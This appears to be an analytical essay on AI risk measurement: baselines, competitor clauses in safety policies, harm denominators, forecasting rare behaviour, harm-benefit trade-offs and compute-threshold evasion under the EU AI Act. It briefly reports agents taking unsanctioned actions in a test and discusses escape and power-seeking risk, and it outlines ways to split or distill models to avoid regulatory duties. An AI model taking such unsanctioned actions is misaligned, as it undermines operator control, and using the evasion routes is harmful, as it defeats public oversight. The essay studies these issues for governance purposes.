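*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines a pre-AI baseline as one without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its main objection is that, with a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Others call this problem "risk creep" or compare it to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up. Alaga and Chen also reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

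The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can shrink each increase by releasing more often. Twenty releases that each add 4.9% raise the risk as much as ten that each add 10%, yet satisfy a limit of 5% per release. A limit on the increase per year would prevent this for one company but not for an industry. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total risk more than triples in a year.

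Risk does not necessarily compound across releases. Some releases may add none, and risk can fall between releases if software makers repair vulnerabilities or developers improve their safeguards. A developer that uses a moving baseline would have to show that these reductions have kept up with the increases, but no one, including the developer, can check this without a fixed reference point.

The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw earlier releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but warns that using existing models as the standard could let total risk grow exponentially. It specifically rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with the same developer's previous one.

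### Competitors as the baseline

The choice of baseline matters in practice when a company's safety policy lets it relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this problem. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

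| Company | How other companies' models could affect its decisions, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower its recommended security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
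| Meta | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The conditions differed widely. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses described how the companies measured a model's effect and contained no explicit offer to lower safeguards.

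These policies change often. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, allowed a comparable exception only in an extreme emergency, and the company broadened the exception in October 2024. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Since GovAI's analysis, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, which now requires it to report a high total risk even if its own contribution is small.

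Meta's rule illustrates a logical problem with this baseline. If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attack that either could enable would still occur if only one were withdrawn. Neither model therefore reaches the threshold, although withdrawing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, although exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would nonetheless hold every owner liable.

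A competitor clause would be less worrying if the company had also set a limit on total risk, but few had clearly done so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that limit, a company can keep comparing itself with its competitors and never reach a point where it has to stop.

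### Whether one company's restraint matters

Defenders of competitor clauses argue that strict safeguards on one product achieve little if attackers can use another. The safeguards also cost money, slow the company down and annoy legitimate customers. If they do not make anyone safer, the company could spend the money on something that does.

How much a company's safeguards reduce successful misuse depends on how many of the attackers they block would switch to a competitor's model. Suppose 300 people a year try to misuse the company's product and its safeguards stop all of them. One in 100 would succeed with a competitor's unprotected model, and the same share would succeed with the company's own product if it removed its safeguards.

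| Blocked attackers who switch to the competitor | Successful attacks a year that the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| None | 3 |

The defence is strongest in the first row, which is most plausible for skilled attackers when a suitable open model is easy to find. Williams and colleagues doubt that this row describes attackers in general. Some may not know that the other model is dangerous, and others may lack the hardware or skill to run it. An attacker might also benefit from using both models, because each may be good at something the other does badly.

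The defence fails for most accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful health advice, a competitor's equally bad chatbot does not protect the first one's users, and the number of people exposed grows when both companies relax their safeguards. It also works poorly for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

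Even where switching is easy, a company needs to know that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Developers find both hard to establish for their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's. Koessler and colleagues warn about companies also counting models that they expect competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

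OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer reduces this danger but does not remove it. If every other company keeps its safeguards slightly above those of the least careful one, the least careful company roughly determines how safe they all are.

A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* showed that marginal risk can be very small even when total risk is very high. In their simplified example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe.

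| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 percentage points |
| Three | 89.3% | 2.9 percentage points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points of risk, but its project is as dangerous as the first developer's. Its marginal risk is low only because the other two have already made a catastrophe likely. That figure may help the third developer decide whether quitting alone would do much good. For a government that could stop all three, the relevant figure is 89.3%.

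Both uses of the comparison are legitimate, so a company that reports marginal risk should also report the total, or at least the change since a fixed date. Anthropic's policy in 2025 partly did this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge what a model could do before safeguards, and considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require. This kept capability results comparable from year to year, though the safeguards required for a given result could still change with what competitors did.

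### What to divide the harm by

Safety statistics usually divide harm by some measure of activity, and the choice of measure can reverse a trend. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the fault tree study, used American coal mining as an example. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per employee rose slightly, so the job itself became a little more dangerous.

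Mechanisation can lower deaths per ton while raising deaths per worker. Suppose a mining company produces 100 million tons of coal a year with 100,000 workers, and 200 of them die. It then buys machines that let 40,000 workers produce the same amount, and 100 die. Deaths per million tons fall from 2 to 1, but deaths per 1,000 workers rise from 2 to 2.5. A manager using the first figure and a union using the second could reach opposite conclusions about safety without either making a mistake.

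Harm from an AI product can be measured per query, per user or per run, where a *run* is one complete attempt at a task and may involve many queries. In an invented example, a developer halves the harm per query in the same year that queries triple from 100 million to 300 million. The number of users grows from 1 million to 1.2 million, while the number of runs stays at 10 million because people give the product longer tasks.

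| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents per million queries | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Harmful incidents per 1,000 users | 1 | 1.25 | +25% |
| Harmful incidents per million runs | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Harmful incidents per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |

The developer's engineers have improved the product's response to a typical query, and the first row is the fairest measure of their work. A customer who wants to know whether a year of using the product has become safer should look at the second row. The public has to deal with 500 more incidents, which only the last row shows directly.

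A rate per query is particularly easy to improve without reducing harm. If an agent sends twice as many queries to complete the same task, harm per query halves even if the outcome is identical. The rate also falls when a product attracts many harmless users, because their queries enlarge the denominator.

Averages over all users can also hide a danger to a few of them. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 10,000 are in a mental health crisis, and it seriously harms 50 people in that group and nobody else. The rate is 5 per million users but 5 per 1,000 people in crisis. Other industries have rules for this. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals. US nuclear regulators separately consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. A single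 average for the larger area would understate a danger that fell mainly on the plant's neighbours.

Risk metrics can also use time as a denominator. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, whereas nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours allows an average of one a century for a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, but one a decade if the fleet grows tenfold. A yearly limit for the whole fleet would require each aircraft to become safer as the fleet grew. Use of current AI products is growing, so a limit per query or per run permits more total harm each year.

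Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. They note that it works less well for biological weapons, which can take several years to develop. If a model helps someone start such a project in March, an assessment that ends in December may record no harm. Assessors could instead count all the harm they expect from one year of use, whenever it occurs.

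### Rates from a small number of runs

A single test can produce several different rates. In August 2026, AISI reported on an exercise in which it gave seven models access to the open internet. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, 0.16 actions per run, or an average of 1.9 actions per run with any unsanctioned actions.

The share of runs better indicates how often an operator would have to intervene, while the number of actions better indicates how much there would be to investigate afterwards. One bad run can also affect the two measures very differently. If a single agent in one of those ten runs had taken 100 more actions, the average would have risen to almost one action per run, but the share of runs would have stayed at 8.2%.

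Five of the models tested in the 122 runs took no unsanctioned action. If AISI gave every model the same number of runs, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together had about 35, and about 29% of those involved an unsanctioned action. Adding runs of a model that takes no unsanctioned action would lower the overall rate without making either of these two safer. An operator choosing a model therefore needs a separate rate for each model.

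Ten cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If the runs were independent and otherwise alike, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of runs that customers start in a year would not give a valid estimate of yearly cases, because AISI had switched off the classifiers and chosen tasks that involved hacking.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at the scale of deployment

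A test that finds no harmful answers does not rule out a large number of them in deployment. If a model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 independent test queries, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a product that answers 100 million similar queries a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to about 30,000 harmful answers a day. A developer cannot remove this uncertainty by testing as many queries as its customers will send.

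Jones and colleagues propose a way to narrow this range in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A model might have a one in a million chance of giving dangerous instructions when given one query and a one in a thousand chance when given another. An ordinary test samples only one or a few answers to each query, so it would probably record both as safe.

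"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" finds that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries (the highest chance that any one query produces the behaviour being tested for) rises predictably as the set grows. A tester can therefore fit a curve to the highest probabilities in a small set and estimate the highest probability in a much larger one. The forecasts worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested.

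The average rate of harmful answers per query can be tiny even if a few queries almost always produce one. Someone who finds such a query can use it repeatedly or publish it, so the worst query in a year of use may matter more than the average query.

The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those people will send, and on some of them being somewhat more likely than the rest to produce the behaviour. Suppose one customer query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing dangerous instructions and all the others have none. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, and results from the other queries show no trend from which to predict it. At 100 million queries a day, customers would receive dangerous instructions about 500 times daily. Attackers make it more likely that tests miss dangerous queries, because they look for kinds of query the testers did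 not try.

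## Weighing harm against benefit for a whole product or for one capability

A rate of harm, whatever its denominator, leaves out the product's benefits. Suppose a coding assistant helps millions of programmers and also has a skill that helps a few hundred criminals break into computers. Some people would weigh the whole product and accept the assistant as it is, because its total benefit far exceeds its total harm. Others would weigh the hacking skill separately and accept it only if its own benefits outweighed its harm, without counting what programmers gain from the rest of the assistant.

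### A product that passes and a capability that fails

In an invented example, a product brings 100 units of benefit a year and does 10 units of harm. One capability accounts for 2 units of the benefit and 8 of the harm. The product as a whole has a net benefit of 90 units, so it easily passes a test that compares total benefit with total harm. The capability alone has a net benefit of −6. If the developer could remove it without changing anything else, the product would bring 98 units of benefit and do 2 units of harm, for a net benefit of 96.

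Both groups have the facts right. The figure of +90 shows that the public is better off with the product than without it, but not whether a different version would be better still.

Developers can rarely remove a capability without affecting other uses. Suppose the developer can only add a filter, which prevents 6 units of harm but also removes 7 units of benefit. The capability provided only 2 units of benefit, so at least 5 of the 7 lost units come from other uses, such as answering programmers whose harmless questions resemble a hacker's. The product's net benefit is now +89, 1 unit lower than without the filter.

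| Version | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole product | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| The product with the capability cleanly removed | 98 | 2 | +96 |
| The product with the filter | 93 | 4 | +89 |

The capability does four times as much harm as good in both cases. Whether to restrict it depends on how the restriction would affect the rest of the product.

### Comparing the available versions

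If *B* is a version's benefit and *H* its harm, the difference between a restricted version and the unrestricted one is

(*B*₁ − *H*₁) − (*B*₀ − *H*₀) = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) − (*B*₀ − *B*₁),

where 0 marks the unrestricted version and 1 the restricted one. The right-hand side is the harm prevented minus the benefit lost. A restriction is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the benefit it costs. The benefit that both versions share cancels out, so a developer can't defend an avoidable danger by pointing to how useful everything else is.

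The assessor should pick the option with the highest *B* − *H* from the versions the developer could actually release and the option of releasing nothing. The whole-product test compares only the unrestricted version with no product. The single-capability test assumes that the capability can be removed cleanly. If it can't, the test can lead the assessor to choose a filter that makes things worse.

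Which versions are available also depends on timing. Suppose the developer needs three more months to remove the capability cleanly. If it hosts the product, it can release now and replace the model later, losing only 1.5 units compared with having the better version from the start. If it plans to publish the weights, it can't replace them later. Waiting three months would lose 22.5 units and then gain 6 a year, so it would take almost four years to make up the loss. These figures assume the harm is spread evenly over time. A small chance of a catastrophe in the first three months could make waiting the better choice in both cases.

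### Tests of separability

A capability is separable to the extent that a developer can remove or restrict it without loss to the rest of the product. An assessor can investigate separability in several ways.

To find out whether a harmful capability shares knowledge with useful ones, engineers can remove it from a copy of the model and test the copy on neighbouring subjects. Suppose removing knowledge of dangerous viruses leaves the programming score unchanged but lowers the vaccine design score from 80% to 60%. The capability is then separable from programming but not from vaccine work. The engineers should also try to restore the capability by retraining the copy or by asking for the knowledge one piece at a time. If an attacker could restore it in an afternoon, the developer has not separated the capability, even if the copy lost little elsewhere.

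Even if a capability shares little with the rest of the model, both defenders and attackers may use it. To test whether their requests can be told apart, the assessor could show real requests to specialists without identifying the senders, and ask which ones came from attackers. If the specialists do no better than chance, a classifier that sees only the same text is unlikely to do much better. Sometimes a finer distinction helps, such as the one Anthropic drew between source code and compiled programs.

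**The filter's errors.** Suppose a filter stops a share *s* of everything people do with the capability, good and bad, and its false alarms cost a share *f* of the benefit from the rest of the product. If the capability has harm *h* and benefit *b*, and the rest of the product has benefit *R*, the filter is worthwhile when

*s*(*h* − *b*) > *fR*.

In the example, *s* is 75%, *h* − *b* is 6 and *R* is 98, so the false alarms must remove less than about 4.6% of the remaining benefit, but they remove about 5.6%. If the rest of the product were ten times as beneficial, the limit would fall to about 0.46%. The product's total benefit therefore matters here, but only because the filter removes part of it.

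The share of sessions that a filter interrupts is a poor estimate of *f*. An interrupted session might have been worth very little, or a weaker model might have answered nearly as well. But the loss can be large if the interruptions fall on a few people doing valuable work. Giving the same real tasks to users with and without the filter would produce a better estimate.

Identity checks can distinguish uses that look the same on screen. Suppose the developer can verify customers who account for 5 of the 7 units of benefit that the filter removes, but only 0.5 of the 6 units of harm that it prevents. If the filter applies only to everyone else, it removes 2 units of benefit and prevents 5.5 of harm, which leaves the product at +93.5. Even after subtracting 1 unit for the checks, this is 2.5 better than no filter. A restriction that does more harm than good when applied to everyone can thus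 be worthwhile when applied to some users. This option is available only while the developer controls access.

### How courts weigh a dangerous feature

American courts have argued over a similar choice for decades. When someone sues over a product's design, the court has to decide whether to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole product or only those of the feature that caused the injury. Owen (1997), in *Toward a Proper Test for Design Defectiveness*, called the second approach "micro-balancing".

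*Micro-balancing* compares only the costs and benefits of the safety feature that the manufacturer left out. Suppose a lawnmower is worth $500 to its owner and causes an average of $20 in injuries. A guard would cost $10 and prevent $15 of the injuries. The mower passes a test of total benefit because its value exceeds its harm by $480, but the missing guard would have prevented more harm than it cost. *Design defects* (Owen, 2008) describes the risk-utility test in the same way, as a test of whether the safety benefits of designing away a foreseeable danger exceed the resulting costs.

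*Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases*, a survey of appellate decisions across the United States, found that judges generally wrote as if a jury should weigh a product's total risks against its total usefulness. It called this formula incorrect, but said that juries ordinarily weigh the benefits and drawbacks of adding the missing feature anyway. If so, the mistake has probably affected the wording of opinions more than the results of trials.

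In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published a restatement of product liability law that put the narrower comparison into a rule. The claimant must prove that the manufacturer could have used a *reasonable alternative design*, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, explain that they drafted the rule to express an older formula for negligence, which comes from a 1947 decision by the judge Learned Hand. A manufacturer is at fault if

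*burden* < *P* × *L*,

where the burden is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the chance of an injury without it and *L* is the loss. For a precaution that prevents only some injuries, the right-hand side becomes the expected loss it prevents, as with the mower's guard.

Twerski and Henderson also wanted to stop courts from condemning whole categories of products, such as alcoholic drinks. Removing the alcohol would protect people who abuse it but destroy the product for everyone else. Because no safer version exists, the only choice is between allowing the whole category and banning it, and courts have left such decisions to legislatures. A lawmaker deciding whether anyone may publish the weights of a very capable model could face the same choice if nobody knows how to remove the danger.

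A 2008 New York case shows how the definition of a product can determine whether another version counts as an alternative design. The plaintiffs claimed that regular cigarettes were badly designed because "light" ones, with less tar and nicotine, were available. The court replied that light cigarettes are no substitute for regular ones, so a ruling against the companies would condemn a whole category. Light cigarettes are an alternative design if the product is "cigarettes", but a different product if it is "regular cigarettes". An AI company could similarly describe its model as a tool for security professionals. A version without hacking skills would then be a different product, although for most customers it would be the same product with less risk.

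An assessor who examines one feature still has to count all its effects. In another 2008 case, a drunk driver hit James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort from behind at high speed. His seat gave way and threw him backwards, causing severe brain damage, and his widow sued. Ford argued that a yielding seat was safer overall than a rigid one across the many types of collision and sizes of passenger that designers have to consider. It also presented expert evidence that the seat might have spared the passenger behind him a worse injury. The Supreme Court of Illinois declined to require proof of an alternative design in every case, but held that juries should weigh a broad range of factors when either side's evidence supports doing so.

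Ford's argument applies to AI filters too. Suppose a filter prevents 3 units of harm from cyberattacks but delays security repairs that would have prevented 4. An assessor who counted only the prevented attacks would approve a filter that makes computers less safe.

Twerski and Henderson claim that in the overwhelming majority of states, a case reaches a jury only with plausible proof of a safer design. They were assessing the success of their own rule, and other lawyers object to that rule. Clune (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, defends the rival *consumer expectations* test, which asks whether a design was as safe as its users expected. Clune argues that restricting this test causes serious problems for injured people and that jurors can use it even in complicated cases.

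The objection about proof is important for AI because an outsider usually can't retrain a company's model to find out whether a safer version would have worked, whereas an injured customer can at least buy another mower and take it apart. An assessor who put the whole burden of proof on critics would therefore seldom find a safer alternative. It makes more sense for the developer to list the versions it considered and give test results for the ones it rejected.

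The law also has exceptions that favour the whole product. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, notes that prescription drugs, vaccines and medical devices receive special treatment because of their high social value. This is easy to defend for a drug with a single active ingredient, since the ingredient that causes the side effect may also treat the disease. The argument is weaker for general-purpose AI, because a developer can often restrict a system's use for one subject and keep selling it for others.

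### Regulations with several provisions

Government economists face the same problem when they assess a regulation that does several things at once. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies to analyse a rule's distinct provisions separately. If one provision affects the costs or benefits of another, agencies should compare the whole rule with and without that provision.

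In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 version with a new one (OMB, 2023). In January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) required OMB's director to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, so the 2003 wording is again the one to consult.

Comparing the whole with and without a part prevents an error that assessing each part separately would cause. Suppose a rule makes factories install a device that reduces pollution and also file monthly reports. The device brings 50 units of benefit and costs 20. The reports on their own bring 5 and cost 15. The rule passes with a net benefit of 20, and dropping the reports seems to raise that to 30.

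But inspectors may need the reports to find out which factories have switched the device off. If the device would bring only 35 units of benefit without the reports, dropping them leaves a net benefit of 35 − 20 = 15, which is worse than the full rule. The reports are therefore worth keeping as part of the rule, even though they fail when assessed separately.

Capabilities can support each other in the same way. The ability to find vulnerabilities may look mostly harmful on its own, but a model that lacks it may write less secure programs. Testing the whole product with that ability removed would measure this loss.

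### How the unit changes the benefit

Benefits depend on the unit of analysis as much as harms do. In September 2026 MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

An assessor who studied only the coding capability might therefore report a very large benefit. One who studied finished software would report a moderate benefit, and one who studied downloads of that software might find hardly any. At the top of the range, activity rises from 100 to 280 and releases from 100 to 130, so releases per unit of activity fall by more than half.

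This can change a decision about a filter. Suppose the coding capability appears to bring 60 units of benefit when the assessor counts activity, and a filter would reduce this by 10% while preventing 3 units of harm. The filter would remove 6 units of benefit, more than the harm it prevents, so the assessor would reject it. If the assessor values the capability by its releases, the benefit might be only a sixth as large, since 30% is a sixth of 180%. The filter would then remove 1 unit of benefit, and the assessor would accept it.

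Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. They miss programs that a company writes for its own use, and an update that makes a popular program more reliable may not attract new users. New software may need time to find an audience. The findings are a good reason to doubt that more code means proportionally more benefit, but they don't show that AI coding tools are useless.

The studies of novices' written protocols and laboratory work suggest that a capability also leads to less harm than the capability alone would indicate. Counting benefit by activity but harm by completed attacks therefore makes a product look better than it is, and doing the reverse makes it look worse.

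Harm and benefit also need to be measured against the same baseline. Suppose three quarters of the people who use the dangerous capability, good and bad, would switch to a competitor if it disappeared. Removing it would then eliminate 0.5 units of benefit and prevent 2 units of harm. A developer that compared the full 2 units of benefit with the 2 units of harm prevented would conclude that the capability does as much good as harm, when it actually does four times as much harm as good.

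### The Oxford convening's view

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) say that risk management should consider benefits, because refusing to release a system means losing its benefits, and an assessment that looks only at harm leaves out that loss. The paper sets out the conclusions of a discussion that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They discussed *risk tiers*, which are categories of expected harm with a planned response for each.

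Caputo and colleagues describe the option of assigning a system to a risk tier first and considering its benefits afterwards. Large benefits might then justify weaker safeguards, or even the release of a high-risk system. But they thought benefits were currently harder to measure than risks. AI will probably contribute to medical breakthroughs, for example, but nobody can say how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer. Other benefits are hard to compare with harms. A rise in national income usually improves people's lives, but there is no obvious way to weigh it against deaths from a terrorist attack. They therefore recommend that risk tiers focus on harm until measurement improves.

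This is a sensible way to decide which systems are too dangerous to release. It gives less help in choosing between two acceptable versions of one product, where a developer that ignored benefits would always pick the more restrictive one. An assessor can combine the two by setting a limit *L* on harm and then choosing the version with the greatest benefit:

maximise *B*(*a*) subject to *H*(*a*) ≤ *L*.

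If the limit on harm is 5 units, the unrestricted product in the example is unacceptable. If clean removal is impossible, the developer can choose between applying the filter to everyone, which gives 93 units of benefit and 4 of harm, and exempting verified users, which gives 98 units of benefit and 4.5 of harm. The second option is better even if the identity checks reduce its benefit by 1 unit. The assessor only has to compare benefits with other benefits, which avoids some of the problems that worried participants at the convening.

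Keeping to a limit can also mean accepting a worse result. If the filter for everyone were the only way to get below 5 units, the developer would have to accept +89 instead of +90. A decision-maker who would never give up that 1 unit does not really have a limit. The suggestion that benefits might justify releasing a high-risk system raises this problem, because a developer could argue for an exception whenever its product is popular.

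### Harms that no benefit should offset

Many people would object to adding up harms and benefits across people. Suppose a product saves 100 million people one hour each a year. A 70-year life contains about 613,000 hours, so the time saved adds up to about 163 lifetimes. If we only summed hours, the product could kill 100 people a year and still count as a net benefit, even if each of them lost a whole lifetime. Most people would probably reject that trade-off, because no one gains anything comparable to what each victim loses.

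Limiting the probability of severe harm is more practical than banning every capability that could contribute to a death. Such a ban would not work because it would cover even the ability to explain chemistry or write an email. In an illustration from Caputo and colleagues, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance would not be. They also say that a developer should not deploy a system if attackers can get around its safeguards and the danger without them exceeds what society tolerates. Participants in the convening did not settle how much risk society should tolerate, but they wanted the public and governments to decide this instead of companies.

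### Who gains and who loses

A total can also hide that gains and losses fall on different people. In the example, customers and the developer may receive all 100 units of benefit while the 10 units of harm fall on hospitals and small businesses that never used the product. Ausness describes personal autonomy as a reason to let people buy dangerous products. That is a good argument about risks buyers take for themselves, but a hospital hit by ransomware did not choose that risk.

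The split also affects what the developer will do voluntarily. Suppose it earns 1 unit of revenue from the dangerous capability and pays for none of the 8 units of harm. It gains by keeping the capability, although the public loses 6 units. If victims could recover a quarter of their losses from the developer, it would pay 2 units to earn 1 and would do better to remove the capability.

An assessor can show who gains and who loses by reporting benefit and harm separately for customers, the developer and outsiders. The assessor still has to decide how much weight to give each group. Restrictions also put some people at a disadvantage. For example, identity checks may suit a large company's security team much better than an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them.

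### How small a slice can be

A critic can make any product that does some harm look unacceptable by judging it on a small enough part of its use. Suppose a capability produces 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm, and the requests that led to a crime account for all of the harm and none of the benefit. Judged on those requests alone, the capability fails any test that weighs harm against benefit. Kitchen knives would also fail if judged only on their use in stabbings, but people don't conclude from this that kitchen knives are badly designed.

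This tactic works only if someone can recognise the harmful requests when they arrive, and the critic picked them out only after learning what happened. If identity checks or a filter could stop them in time, those requests are a fair unit of analysis, but the critic should also count any legitimate use that the restriction would stop. Otherwise, nobody could have removed only the harmful requests.

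Even parts of a product that a developer can restrict may be too small to judge one at a time. Suppose ten filters each remove 1 unit of benefit and would each prevent 1.5 units of harm if used alone. Judged separately, each filter is worth adding. But if they mostly stop the same attackers, all ten together might prevent only 3 units of harm while removing 10 units of benefit. The assessor should therefore test each new filter on a product that already has the others, and stop adding filters when the next one would remove more benefit than the harm it prevents.

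## Splitting a system to stay below a threshold

Whoever defines the unit of analysis can keep dividing a system until no part reaches a threshold. For example, if a legal duty applies to any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, a company that trains two models just below that amount has no such duty, even if its customers use the two together.

### When splitting pays

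Suppose a duty begins at 100 units of computing power and costs $5 million to fulfil. A company needs 240 units for its project, so it could stay below the threshold with three parts of 80 units each. If each extra part costs $1 million in duplicated work and lost quality, splitting costs $2 million and saves $5 million. In general, splitting into *n* parts pays when

(*n* − 1)*d* < *F*,

where *d* is the cost of each extra part and *F* is the cost of the duty.

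With AI models, *d* is often very large, because three models trained with 80 units each usually can't do what one model trained with 240 can. Splitting is attractive only if the company can recover the capability. It could train one model in several stages, merge the weights of several models, or build a product that sends each request to one of several specialised models. It could also use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

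Companies also divide systems for ordinary reasons. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and training in stages lets engineers learn from each stage. Division alone is therefore poor evidence of evasion. Stronger evidence would be a company changing its plans soon after a threshold was announced, or far more models falling just below the threshold than just above it. Even then, a regulator would need the company's design documents to learn why it divided the work.

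*Avoision* is conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies could engage in it under the EU AI Act. No regulator appears to have publicly found that a developer split a training run to stay below a compute threshold, but this is weak evidence that none has done so, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

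### Models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The provider must test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

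Several of the counting rules make simple splitting useless. Everything a company develops from a model's first large training run onward counts as the same model, so the company can't restart the count by renaming a retrained version. If it merges the weights of several models, it must add up the compute used to train them. Four models of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP once merged, which is above the threshold. A company that trains on unpublished synthetic data must also count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data it discarded.

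Distillation is the main exception, because the guidelines do not require a company to count the compute that trained the larger "teacher" model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer might use this by training a teacher above the threshold and selling only the smaller model. Suppose the teacher takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10²⁴ to generate private training data, and the smaller model takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The company would count 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold, although the product depends on more than ten times the compute counted.

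Other parts of the guidelines might close this gap. They mention distillation as one reason to read "model" broadly, so a regulator could argue that the teacher and the smaller model are stages of one model. They also treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product, which might cover the teacher. Both arguments are plausible, but they fit poorly with the explicit permission to leave out the teacher's training. A better safeguard is that the 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption, so the Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

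Designation works less well for a product made of several models. Suppose a company trains six specialist models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, keeps their weights separate, and uses a small program to choose which one answers. Training all six takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no single model reaches the threshold. If each model is unremarkable alone, the Commission may have no single model to designate, even if the combination is very capable.

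A company could also divide one training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to *structuring* in finance, where someone makes many small deposits to avoid the report to the authorities that a large one would trigger. It argues that the method becomes impractical if the threshold is slightly above the size of current models, because a new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last and the developer would have to use more than ten providers. The EU rules require the developer to add up the compute from all providers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the total a developer reports.

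### Systems and their stated purpose

The AI Act's duties for *high-risk systems* depend on a different unit, the system together with its intended purpose. They cover uses such as recruitment and will take effect for most listed uses on 2 December 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system will count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A provider can therefore affect its duties by how it describes the product.

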